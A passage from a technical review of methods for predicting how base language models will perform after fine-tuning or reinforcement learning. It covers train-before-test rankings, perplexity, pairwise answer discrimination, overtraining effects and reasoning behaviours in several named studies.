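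Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, address this by fine-tuning every model on a benchmark's training examples before testing it. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues in the previous section.) The study covered 61 models from six families, 37 base and 24 instruction-tuned, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each. For each model and benchmark, the researchers trained for up to five passes, tried three learning rates, kept the version that did best on separate validation questions and scored it on the test. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

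The study compares rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means the rankings agree fully, and a τ of 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance.

Without fine-tuning, the average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, meaning they ranked about 76 percent of model pairs in the same order. Fine-tuning raised the average to 0.76, or 88 percent of model pairs, and improved agreement for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The largest change was for NQ-Open, a set of factual questions with open answers, whose average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Putting five worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning raised the overall average only to 0.61, so a few examples only partly substitute for fine-tuning.

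The first principal component also accounted for more of the variation in scores after fine-tuning, rising from 70 percent to 86 percent. Ruan and colleagues had found smaller components that seemed to reflect mathematics and programming. Those components may have come partly from uneven practice, but this is hard to settle because only two of the 24 benchmarks cover mathematics and none cover programming.

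### Perplexity before, scores after

Train-before-test requires fine-tuning every model, so it can't make predictions from the base model alone. But Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt also measured each model's perplexity before fine-tuning, in bits per byte, on three collections of text from 2025: Wikipedia articles, StackExchange questions and arXiv abstracts. All the models were older than the text. For base models, the ranking by perplexity before fine-tuning agreed with the ranking by score after fine-tuning with an average τ of 0.78, which means the two rankings put about 89 percent of model pairs in the same order. Perplexity predicted a benchmark's fine-tuned ranking about as well as fine-tuned scores on another benchmark did.

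For instruction-tuned models, the same τ was only 0.51. Instruction tuning tends to raise benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so perplexity is no longer a reliable measure of the underlying model's quality. A developer using this predictor must therefore measure perplexity before instruction tuning. The high proportion of instruction data in recent mid-training may already make the predictor somewhat less reliable, but the study did not test this.

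A small software fault can also ruin the measurement. Gemma models need a special marker at the start of every input, and the standard testing program leaves it out when it cuts long documents into pieces. As a result, Gemma-2-9B scored 2.2 bits per byte on Wikipedia, twice as bad as a Pythia model less than a twentieth of its size. Gemma-2-9B beat the Pythia model on the short abstracts, which rarely need cutting. The team excluded all the Gemma models from the perplexity results, leaving 33 base models.

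The benchmarks include two sets of medical questions, MedMCQA and HeadQA. The study did not measure perplexity on medical text, so it shows only how well perplexity on general text predicts scores on these questions. The values below are τ between base models' perplexity before fine-tuning and their scores afterward.

| Text used for perplexity | MedMCQA (medicine) | HeadQA (medicine) | MathQA (mathematics) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
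|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| StackExchange questions | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| arXiv abstracts | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

Loss on general text predicted the medical rankings about as well as it predicted everything else. The choice of text made some difference, and StackExchange questions did best on three of the four, but with 33 models these gaps could be partly due to chance.

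Domain text is still necessary for some models. If almost any text predicts almost any benchmark, perplexity is probably measuring overall strength, which in this set depends heavily on size and pretraining compute. Predicting medical performance from unrelated text works as long as models that are stronger in general are also stronger in medicine. It would fail for a model whose developer had removed most of the biology from its training data or added a great deal of it. A developer would most want a domain-specific measurement in those cases, and the results of Hernandez and colleagues with added code suggest that such differences in data do carry over to fine-tuning.

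Model size explains a lot of the agreement. Among models with seven to eight billion parameters, the average τ between benchmarks after fine-tuning was 0.28, which means that two benchmarks agreed on the order of 64 percent of model pairs. In the other size groups, the average ranged from 0.42 to 0.70. Some groups had only five or six models, so these numbers are noisy, but every group was below the overall 0.76. The team did not report how well perplexity predicts performance within these groups. It could do badly, since Zeng and colleagues found in controlled experiments that ordinary perplexity did worse than guessing among models of equal size.

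The fine-tuning was also light. The team used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and did no reinforcement learning. In 22 of the 24 benchmarks, the model only has to give the right option a higher probability than the others. The team also dropped five benchmarks, including a medical one, because more than a fifth of the models did not improve on them with fine-tuning. That was sensible for comparing models, but it removed cases where fine-tuned results might have been harder to predict. Also, like any measure of ranking, τ does not measure the absolute level of skill.

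### Picking the better of two answers

Ordinary loss treats every token alike, so a wrong drug name counts for no more than an unexpected choice of adjective. The method that Li and colleagues call RuDE, for rubric-based discriminative evaluation, instead checks whether a base model prefers a good answer to a slightly flawed one. The score is the share of pairs for which

log p(good answer | question) > log p(flawed answer | question).

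The reasoning is that post-training shifts probability towards good answers, so a model that already favours them needs to change less. The definition compares the probabilities of whole answers, but in the experiments the prompt contains two solved examples followed by both answers as options A and B, and the base model picks one.

Li and colleagues built the pairs from four existing benchmarks that grade answers against written criteria. Gemini 3 Pro writes an answer, GPT-4.1 checks it against every criterion, and the two repeat this until the answer meets them all. Gemini then writes a second answer of similar length that breaks a chosen number of criteria and still meets the rest. In one medical example, a doctor asks about resuscitation guidelines, and one criterion penalises any answer that recommends vasopressin alone in place of epinephrine. A flawed answer could make only that mistake.

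The final set has 28,683 pairs, with 12,433 on law and finance, 7,739 on creative writing, 4,838 on complicated instructions and 3,673 on medicine. The team checked 100 by hand and agreed with the labels on 92. Pairs get easier as the flawed answer breaks more criteria. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model overall, picked the right answer in 93.1 percent of the AdvancedIF pairs where the flawed answer broke five criteria and 70.1 percent of those where it broke one.

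Li and colleagues report correlations above 0.9 between RuDE results and scores after instruction tuning, including the 0.91 on AdvancedIF from the first section. Standard knowledge tests such as MMLU correlated only weakly with later scores on HealthBench, the medical benchmark. For open-ended answers, RuDE therefore looks like a clear improvement on the usual tests of base models.

### Sixteen models and a check on three

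The evidence for these correlations is limited. Li and colleagues list 16 base models, eight of them from Alibaba's Qwen series. Even if all 16 were independent, a correlation of 0.91 would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.75 to 0.97. The models also range from four billion parameters to a trillion, so model size alone might predict the outcome fairly well. Comparing these measures with size or compute would therefore be a harder test than comparing them with MMLU.

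The outcomes come from instruction-tuned models that developers had already released, each made with its developer's own method m and budget B. RuDE's high correlation is in one way more impressive because it held despite this variation. But a company that is good at pretraining is probably also good at post-training, and the correlation can't separate the effects of the two.

Li and colleagues trained three base models on HealthBench with the same reinforcement learning method for 200 steps, basing rewards on the written criteria.

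| Base model | RuDE accuracy on medical pairs | Final place after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.6% | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.9% | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7% | 3 |

Qwen3-4B-Base did better than Qwen2.5-7B-Base, which has nearly twice as many parameters, so a forecast based on size would have been wrong. But with only three models, a random guess at the ranking would be right one time in six. Qwen3 is also the newer generation, and many people would have picked it without measuring anything.

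Qwen2.5-7B scored well below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers, even though these pairs had five broken criteria and should have been the easiest. One possible explanation is that the items are long, averaging more than 11,000 tokens across the four domains. A weak base model may lose track of the prompt and fail to give a valid choice. RuDE would then partly measure whether a model can handle a long multiple-choice prompt, which fine-tuning can teach quickly.

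Another experiment points to the same problem. Li and colleagues tried pairing the best and worst of 32 natural answers by a strong model. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base was right 7 to 12 percent of the time, and GPT-5 was right 27 percent of the time when judging its own answers. They conclude that such pairs are too hard, but difficulty alone should push accuracy towards 50 percent. Either the models systematically preferred the worse answers, or many of their responses did not count as choices.

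Li and colleagues call a high RuDE score necessary but not sufficient for good results after post-training, because a model may recognise a good answer without being able to write one. The main worry for someone choosing a model to develop is that a high-scoring model could still turn out badly, but for a release decision it matters more whether a high score is really necessary. If it were, a low score would be a reason to believe that nobody could make the model good at the task. The below-chance scores make that doubtful, because a model that fails on the format could still know the subject.

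The score also doesn't correspond to a fixed level of skill. DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy changes by 23 points depending on the number of broken criteria. A developer could fit a line from RuDE accuracy to benchmark scores, but the line would show what a handful of companies had achieved with their own base models by early 2026. Someone with a better method could exceed it, as happened with the compute-based line for mathematics.

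## Controlled pretraining experiments

Public models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which difference makes a predictor work. Some teams therefore pretrain their own models, varying one or two things, and then fine-tune them all in the same way. Because pretraining is expensive, most of these models have a billion parameters or fewer.

### Fifty versions of one model

Zeng and colleagues made their 50 variants by continuing the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter model for 100 billion tokens in different ways. Thirty-five of them combine one of seven training objectives with one of five learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights. The other 15 were trained on different mixtures of data, only on documents of a certain length, or on documents labeled with their source. The team then fine-tuned every variant on commonsense reasoning, on answering questions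 with a retrieved document in the prompt, and on answering questions from memory.

The experiments compared ordinary perplexity with several alternatives, including few-shot scores, which measure how well a model performs when its prompt contains a few solved examples and its weights are unchanged. For each predictor, the table gives the share of model pairs in which the model with the better score also did better after fine-tuning.

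| Predictor | Commonsense | With documents | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on hidden passages | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Few-shot score, from memory | 44% | 45% | 47% |
| Few-shot score, with documents | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Learned combination | 75% | 73% | 75% |

Few-shot scores on the same task did not reliably predict fine-tuned scores better than few-shot scores on a different task. For example, few-shot scores for answering questions with documents predicted fine-tuned scores for answering from memory better than few-shot scores for answering from memory did.

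The learned combination is a classifier trained on 30 of the variants and tested on pairs from the other 20, with results averaged over 20 random splits. On the same splits, the best few-shot score was right in 69, 72 and 68 percent of pairs for the three task groups. The classifier was about seven percentage points more accurate on two of the groups and almost no better on the third. It relied quite heavily on ordinary perplexity, probably because perplexity usually picks the wrong model and the classifier can learn to reverse that prediction. This works within this set of models, but a classifier that has learned to associate high perplexity with better fine-tuned performance would do badly on models of different sizes.

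The few-shot score and the classifier were much more accurate when two models differed more after fine-tuning. They were right about half the time for the fifth of pairs with the smallest difference, and about 90 percent of the time for the fifth with the largest. This is good enough for screening. Keeping the classifier's top seven or eight of the 20 models in each test set was enough to include the best one, although a developer would still have to fine-tune more than a third of the models.

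### Why perplexity did worse than guessing

An accuracy of 33 percent is far enough below chance to show that perplexity was informative, but in reverse, since the model with lower perplexity usually performed worse after fine-tuning. Perplexity also became less accurate as the gap between the models grew.

The training objectives explain much of this. Ordinary perplexity measures next-token prediction, but some variants were trained on a different objective, span corruption, which hides about 15 percent of the text in passages averaging three tokens and trains the model to fill them in. This gives the model less training in next-token prediction, so its ordinary perplexity is worse, but it may still fine-tune very well. The two variants with the worst ordinary perplexity of the 50 were trained with span corruption. After fine-tuning, they scored about 75 percent on commonsense reasoning,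 while the five next-token variants trained on the same data scored 70 or 71 percent.

The objective doesn't fully explain the reversal, because Zeng and colleagues' full published results also show it within each of the seven objectives. Each time, the variant with the highest learning rate had worse ordinary perplexity than the one with the lowest, but a better commonsense score after fine-tuning. Most public base models learn by next-token prediction, so mismatched objectives are rarely a problem when comparing them, but their developers do choose different learning rates.

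The study provides less evidence about data, which developers probably change more often than the objective. Six next-token variants differed only in their data mixture, and their commonsense scores after fine-tuning were all within about two points of each other, so there was little difference to predict. With a single solved example in the prompt, the variant trained on nearly a quarter code scored at least nine points below the other five on commonsense reasoning. Fine-tuning removed almost all of this gap, so the low few-shot score would have misled a developer trying to predict the variant's fine-tuned performance.

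Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, tested data mixtures more directly. They pretrained models with 240 million and one billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material, gave them all the same SFT, and compared accuracy before and after on 20 benchmarks. The average correlation between accuracy before and after SFT was 0.49 for the smaller models and 0.59 for the larger ones. On average, then, models with higher base scores tended to score higher after SFT, but a correlation of 0.59 accounts for only about 35 percent of the variation. Two benchmarks, WinoGrande and MNLI, had correlations of about −0.3 at the smaller size, but chance could easily produce such values with only nine models, so they aren't good evidence of a real reversal.

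### More pretraining, worse fine-tuning

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that the latest checkpoint of a pretraining run can be the wrong one to fine-tune. A forecast based on loss would always favour that checkpoint, because loss usually keeps falling during the run. The researchers fine-tuned saved checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an early Allen Institute model, on a dataset of assistant conversations, using the learning rate that worked best for each checkpoint.

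The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3 percent lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2 percent lower on standard benchmarks. Overall, it did no better than a model pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

Seven-billion-parameter OLMo models did not show the effect when trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the small model. If this ratio determines when the effect appears, which nobody has established, a seven-billion-parameter model would show it at roughly 17 trillion tokens, close to the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3 8B.

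Springer and colleagues attribute the problem to progressive sensitivity, meaning that a given change to the weights does more damage the longer a model has been pretrained. The OLMo checkpoints can't prove this, because they came from a single run in which the learning rate fell as the token count rose. So they trained new models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, perplexity on web text rose more in models that had been pretrained longer. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than its sensitivity grows. Later, sensitivity grows faster than the model improves, and perplexity after adding noise starts to rise.

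They also prove a version of this for a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Let σ be the strength of the next feature, d the number of dimensions and γ the size of the noise. Without noise, learning the feature reduces the loss by σ². But it also gives the noise another direction in which to do harm, at a cost of about 2dγ²σ, so

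change in loss after noise ≥ (2dγ² − σ) · σ.

Once the remaining features are weaker than 2dγ², learning them makes the disturbed model worse. With d = 100 and γ² = 0.001, for example, the threshold is σ = 0.2. The proof makes the mechanism plausible, but we can't use a linear network to predict when a real language model will reach that point.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) compared fine-tuned models that had reached the same SFT loss and found that those fine-tuned with lower learning rates had kept more of their general ability. They attribute this loss of ability to lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which leaves the model in a sharper region, where small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. Consistent with this, *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*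 found that models pretrained with a constant learning rate could perform worse before SFT than models pretrained with a falling rate, yet perform best after the same SFT.

*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data or switching gradually from pretraining to fine-tuning also reduces the effect. The practical loss may be small anyway. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) fine-tuned successive checkpoints on the same kind of conversations, and the models fine-tuned from late checkpoints won nearly half of their comparisons with the model fine-tuned from the final checkpoint.

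A developer therefore shouldn't count on overtraining to protect released weights, because anyone with moderate skill can lower the learning rate or mix in ordinary text to limit the damage. The damage also fell mostly on abilities that a specialised user may not need. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned small models on mathematics and code at the best learning rate, longer pretraining eventually made the models worse at predicting general web text, but not at the mathematics or code itself.

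Some differences between base models appear only after a second round of fine-tuning. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) varied the amount of music-related text in pretraining, then fine-tuned every model on such text. The models then had nearly the same loss on music-related text, but after further fine-tuning on chemistry, those pretrained on more of it retained more of what they had learned about music. This matters because people often fine-tune public models that someone else has already fine-tuned.

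### Which habits reinforcement learning strengthens

All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, whereas *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning. It pretrained models with 150 million and one billion parameters on mathematical text plus up to three sets of solved problems, each with a recognisable style. TinyGSM contains short programs written by GPT-3.5, OpenMathInstruct1 contains code in a different format, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language. *Echo Chamber* then trained the models on GSM8K questions with RLVR and tracked the style of their answers.

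In nearly every run, the model came to answer mostly in one style. A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three sets switched almost entirely to TinyGSM-style programs during its first pass through the questions, and most of its gain in accuracy came at the same time. Its pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training, probably because its answers had become less varied. A stronger penalty for moving away from the base model kept pass@64 stable and preserved some answers in other styles, while single-attempt accuracy stayed about the same.

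The one-billion-parameter model had the same pretraining data, but RLVR led it to answer in ordinary language. Before RLVR, this was its rarest style, and its TinyGSM-style answers were more accurate. Choosing the base model's most common or most accurate style would therefore have given the wrong prediction.

Most of the 150-million-parameter models settled on the style in which they were already most accurate. An exception came from a pair of models pretrained on TinyGSM plus either four or eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1. Before RLVR, the two models had a similar mix of styles, with more answers in OpenMathInstruct1's style than in TinyGSM's. The model with four copies switched to TinyGSM's style and improved. The model with eight copies settled on OpenMathInstruct1's style, although its TinyGSM-style answers had been more accurate, and it ended up less accurate than the first. Chance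 may have played some part, since this is a single pair of runs, but two base models that look alike on sensible measurements can still respond to the same RLVR in opposite ways.

Base scores were much better predictors on MATH-500, a harder set of problems that the RLVR training did not include. These are the single-attempt results for the one-billion-parameter models. MMQA is another set of solved problems.

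| Solved problems in pretraining | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| TinyGSM + 4 copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6% | 12.6% |
| TinyGSM + OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% | 43.6% |
| TinyGSM + OpenMathInstruct1 + OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% | 43.8% |
| OpenMathInstruct2 + MMQA | 34.6% | 44.4% |

The models rank in the same order before and after RLVR, apart from a tie. But most of this agreement comes from one large difference: whether pretraining included OpenMathInstruct2, whose problems resemble those in MATH-500. Models trained on it gained about ten points from RLVR, while the other two gained four or five. A prediction that assumed equal gains would have underestimated the better models' improvement by about half.

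### Across sizes and within one size

These results are consistent with the evidence that loss predicts fine-tuned performance. Most of that evidence, including the train-before-test study, comes from models of very different sizes. Larger models tend to have both lower loss and better fine-tuned performance, which makes the correlation between the two strong. Models of equal size differ in loss because of their training recipes, and changing the recipe can affect loss and fine-tuned performance differently.

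A simple invented model makes the reversal easy to see. Let s be a model's scale and r a recipe choice that raises both its loss and its score after fine-tuning, as a higher learning rate did for Zeng's variants. Suppose that

loss = −s + r and score = s + r,

with s and r varying independently. The correlation between loss and score is then

(Var r − Var s) / (Var r + Var s).

If scale has three times the standard deviation of the recipe choice, the correlation is (1 − 9)/(1 + 9) = −0.8, and low loss appears to be a strong sign of high capability after fine-tuning. If all the models are the same size, Var s is zero and the correlation is +1, so lower loss always goes with lower capability after fine-tuning.

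*Before They Can Solve* (2026) studied coding agents by giving the same SFT to three base models, including NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano and the larger Nemotron 3 Super. On the decisive actions in recorded coding sessions, Nano had a loss of 0.149 bits per byte and Super had 0.100. After SFT, Nano solved 28.5 percent of SWE-bench Verified and Super solved 53.1 percent. The model with the lower loss solved more, as one would expect for models of different sizes, but three models can't show whether loss would also predict results among models of equal size.

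Recipe changes don't always reverse the relationship. Base scores correlated positively with fine-tuned scores across Fan's data mixtures, and they ranked Zhao's models correctly on MATH-500. But the direction can depend on details a developer doesn't think to measure. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) varied 30 percent of the pretraining data and found that the synthetic tasks models learned most readily were not the ones that helped most with code. The best mixture included one easily learned set of tasks as a quarter of that 30 percent. When the same set made up the full 30 percent, the models did worse at code than models trained with no synthetic data.

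For a new release, it is therefore useful to know how well a predictor works among models of similar size and compute that differ in recipe. A high correlation across all sizes doesn't show this, because the predictor could still be worse than guessing among those models. New base models often use both more compute and a different mid-training mixture than their predecessors. Loss may predict the effect of the extra compute quite well but miss the effect of the new mixture, or get its direction wrong.

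### From small models to large ones

Small models are well suited to refuting general rules and testing explanations. The 50 variants are enough to show that lower perplexity doesn't always mean better performance after fine-tuning. With small models, Springer could also separate the effect of pretraining length from that of the learning rate, which wasn't possible with the public checkpoints. Teams can repeat runs and publish all their data, which makes cause and effect much easier to establish than with public models.

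These experiments are a much weaker guide to what a large model will do. Going from 150 million to one billion parameters was enough to change which style RLVR strengthened. In Fan's experiments, accuracy before SFT predicted accuracy afterwards better at the larger size, but the average correlation between confidence (the probability a model gives to its chosen answer) before and after SFT fell from 0.66 to 0.41. Each study tested only two sizes, too few to show whether these trends continue, and some public base models have a trillion parameters, a thousand times as many as the largest models in either study.

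Short training runs can also mislead because a small, high-quality source may appear only once in a short trial but many times in the full run, so the best mixture for the trial may be wrong for the final model. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) tests shrinking the source in the trial so that it repeats as often as it would in the full run. Those tests measured loss after pretraining, so they don't show whether the chosen mixture also gives the best model after fine-tuning.

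A small model's failure to improve is particularly weak evidence that a larger one would also fail. After RLVR on GSM8K, Zhao's one-billion-parameter models showed little or no gain in single-attempt accuracy on recent problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, although their pass@64 improved. A larger model might solve such problems often enough for RLVR to reinforce the successes.

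## Reasoning behaviours before reinforcement learning

RLVR strengthens behaviours that a model already shows at least occasionally. *Echo Chamber* found this for styles of answer, and it could also hold for habits of reasoning, such as checking a result or giving up on a failing approach. If it does, a developer could sample answers from a base model, count how often these habits appear, and use the counts to predict how much RLVR would improve the model.

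In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on two base models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. They trained both to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, given 25, 30, 3 and 4, a player can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game takes a fair amount of searching but little mathematical knowledge, so how much mathematics was in each model's training data matters less.

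Both models started with similarly low accuracy on the game. Both then trained for 250 steps with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm), making four attempts at each problem. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and correct formatting earned a bonus of 0.1. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. By the end, Qwen solved about 60 percent of the problems and Llama about 30 percent. The base models' accuracy on the game would not have predicted this gap.

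### Counting four behaviours

To explain the difference, Gandhi and colleagues looked for four behaviours in the models' answers. The examples below are invented, and all use the problem of making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4.

| Behaviour | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checks a result against what the problem requires | "(30 − 25) × 4 + 3 is 23, which isn't 32." |
| Backtracking | Drops a failing approach and tries another | "Multiplying 5 by 4 straight away doesn't work, so I'll add the 3 first." |
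| Subgoal setting | Chooses an intermediate result to aim for | "First I'll make a small number from 30 and 25." |
| Backward chaining | Works back from the target | "32 is 4 × 8, so I need to get 8 from 25, 30 and 3." |

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, counted how many distinct times each of the four behaviours occurred in each answer. It was given one question per behaviour, with some examples of what to look for. The measurement is the average count per answer.

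Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen's counts were substantially higher than Llama's for all four behaviours. During training, verification and backtracking became more common in Qwen's answers as its accuracy rose, while Llama continued to show little of either. Gandhi and colleagues also measured a much larger base model, Llama-3.1-70B. It had higher counts than the small Llama but lower ones than Qwen-2.5-3B, and it rarely backtracked. The counts therefore don't simply track size or general ability. They did not train the 70-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, which would have been a good test of whether a strong model with few of these habits also stalls.

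Late in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until it found the answer. It was arguably still checking its work, but a classifier that looks for explicit statements could easily miss this.

### Giving Llama the missing habits

Two models can differ in many ways, so the comparison alone can't show that the behaviours caused the difference. Gandhi and colleagues therefore added the behaviours to Llama by "priming", a short round of SFT before reinforcement learning. For the training data, they instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write solutions to Countdown problems using only specified behaviours. One dataset contained only backtracking, three combined backtracking with one of the other behaviours, and one used all four. Each dataset had 1,000 examples, and the models trained on them for five epochs.

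After priming on these datasets, both models improved substantially under reinforcement learning, and Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's performance. In the models primed with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. But the latter two survived when the priming data had paired them only with backtracking. All five datasets included backtracking, so the experiment can't show whether another behaviour, such as verification, would have been enough without it.

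The team tested whether priming helped Llama only by teaching it to write longer answers, which give a model more computation per problem. They used two control datasets, one with no reasoning and one with meaningless placeholder tokens that matched the length of the four-behaviour solutions. Llama models primed on either ended at roughly 30 to 35 percent, about where the unprimed model had finished. Training on empty reasoning also harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the behaviours it had started with.

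When the team primed Llama only on Countdown solutions that used all four behaviours but reached the wrong answer, it did just as well after reinforcement learning as when primed on Claude's correct solutions. This is strong evidence that the correct answers weren't what helped. Even a wrong solution contains plenty of valid arithmetic and a sensible search, though, so Llama may have learned something about the game along with the habits.

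The last intervention used more general text. Gandhi and colleagues first used Qwen-2.5-32B to search for the four behaviours in 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages. Backtracking and verification were rare even there. They then used the same model to sort OpenWebMath documents by whether they showed the behaviours and to rewrite each one as a question, a train of thought and an answer. This produced two sets of 8.3 million tokens, one rich in the behaviours and one with hardly any. After continued pretraining on the rich set, Llama improved about as much as Qwen did under reinforcement learning on Countdown, but it improved little after continued pretraining on the other set.

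Gandhi and colleagues describe the rewriting in two ways. In the main text it preserves whatever behaviours the original documents had, but in the appendix they also instructed Qwen-2.5-32B to include the behaviours when it rewrote the rich set. Some of the habits may therefore have come from the larger Qwen model and not from the web pages. That hardly matters to someone who wants a better Llama, but it makes the result weaker evidence about natural pretraining data. (How Qwen came by its own habits is a matter for the section on undisclosed training data, along with *OctoThinker* and the experiments with spurious rewards.)

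### A deficit that 1,000 examples removed

Suppose Llama's developer had counted reasoning behaviours before release and predicted that reinforcement learning would do little for the model on this kind of problem. The prediction would have been right for PPO applied directly to the base model. But it would have been about 30 percentage points too low as an upper bound, because the best result depends on every method in M, not only the most obvious one.

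The extra step also took little compute. In five passes through 1,000 examples, the model read 5,000 solutions. The 250 steps of PPO, with the team's settings of 256 problems per step and four attempts at each, required 256,000 sampled answers. Priming therefore used about 2 percent as many answers as the reinforcement learning that followed. The continued pretraining was small too, at roughly one token for every 700,000 in Olmo 3's pretraining. Anyone able to run the reinforcement learning could also have run either of these steps, so a developer could not defend an M that includes PPO but leaves out priming.

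Behaviour counts are more useful as a warning than as reassurance, because high counts are a reason to expect large gains, while low counts may only identify what someone needs to add. A developer could prime the model on the missing behaviours and repeat the test before release. This would raise the lower bound on the model's potential, but it would cover only the behaviours that someone had thought to look for.

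### Ten base models

Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models on one game. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on ten base models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. (This is not the team that made the 50 variants in the previous section.) They applied reinforcement learning directly to each one, using about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. They then used GPT-4o to measure the share of each model's answers on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, that showed verification, backtracking, subgoal setting or enumeration. Enumeration means going through the possible cases one by one. It replaced backward chaining, which was not relevant to these problems.

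The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for six of the ten models.

| Base model | Before | After | Gain | Behaviours during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 45.9 | 61.9 | 16.0 | Strong from the start, little change |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.3 | 55.2 | 14.9 | Strong from the start, little change |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 | 49.6 | 22.0 | Verification and backtracking rose from almost 0 to about 50% |
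| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 | 29.2 | 17.9 | Enumeration and verification rose three- to fourfold |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 22.0 | 11.4 | Enumeration and verification rose three- to fourfold |
| Mistral-7B | 5.3 | 18.6 | 13.3 | Low throughout |

Initial behaviours did not determine the gain. Mistral-Small-24B started with almost no verification or backtracking but gained more than either of the two Qwen models, which started with the most of these behaviours. This is partly because the Qwen models had less room to improve. Qwen-2.5-7B, for instance, already solved 88 percent of GSM8K and finished at 92 percent. But gains also ranged from 11 to 22 points among the models that started with few of the behaviours. Mistral-7B never acquired them and still gained 13 points, about two-thirds of which came from GSM8K, the easiest of the six benchmarks.

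The models' initial scores predicted their final scores well, but not their gains. Across all ten models, the average score before training has a correlation of 0.97 with the average after training but only 0.35 with the gain, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of ten. A high correlation with the final score would be expected because the models differ so much in size.

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B picked up verification without any priming, which is also surprising after the Countdown results. These models are larger than Llama-3.2-3B and the problems are different, but the amount of sampling may also matter. Zeng and colleagues sampled 8,192 answers at every step, eight for each of 1,024 problems. A habit that appears in one answer in a thousand would turn up about eight times per step, and reinforcement learning could strengthen it if those answers were correct more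 often than the rest. A developer who read 500 answers from the same base model would have a 61 percent chance of never seeing it. A habit charted as "almost 0" may therefore be absent, or it may be common enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

Training choices also mattered a great deal. Mistral-7B did worse as the problems got harder, and on the hardest set its answers grew longer while its accuracy stayed flat. Qwen-2.5-7B did best on that set. A penalty for failing to put the final answer in a box caused training to collapse for Llama-3.1-8B, which could not follow the format reliably at first and so lost reward for correct reasoning. Training Mistral-Small-24B was unstable with one or four attempts per problem, and after 100 steps the average was about six points higher with 32 attempts than with eight. Someone who tried only one of these settings might easily conclude that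 a model has little potential.

SFT before reinforcement learning can also do harm, which complicates the lesson from Countdown. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on OpenHermes-2.5, a general dataset, for different numbers of steps and then applied the same reinforcement learning to each version. Without SFT, the model's average score after reinforcement learning was 49.6. The average fell to 44.6 with 20 steps of SFT (about 10,000 examples) and to 34.0 with 4,000 steps. Fine-tuning on short mathematical solutions also limited how much verification, backtracking and enumeration the model later developed. Gandhi's priming examples probably worked because they demonstrated searching, while ordinary SFT examples mostly show a direct route to the answer. A pre-release test that starts with conventional SFT could therefore make a model look much less capable than it could become.

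### Prompts and counting methods

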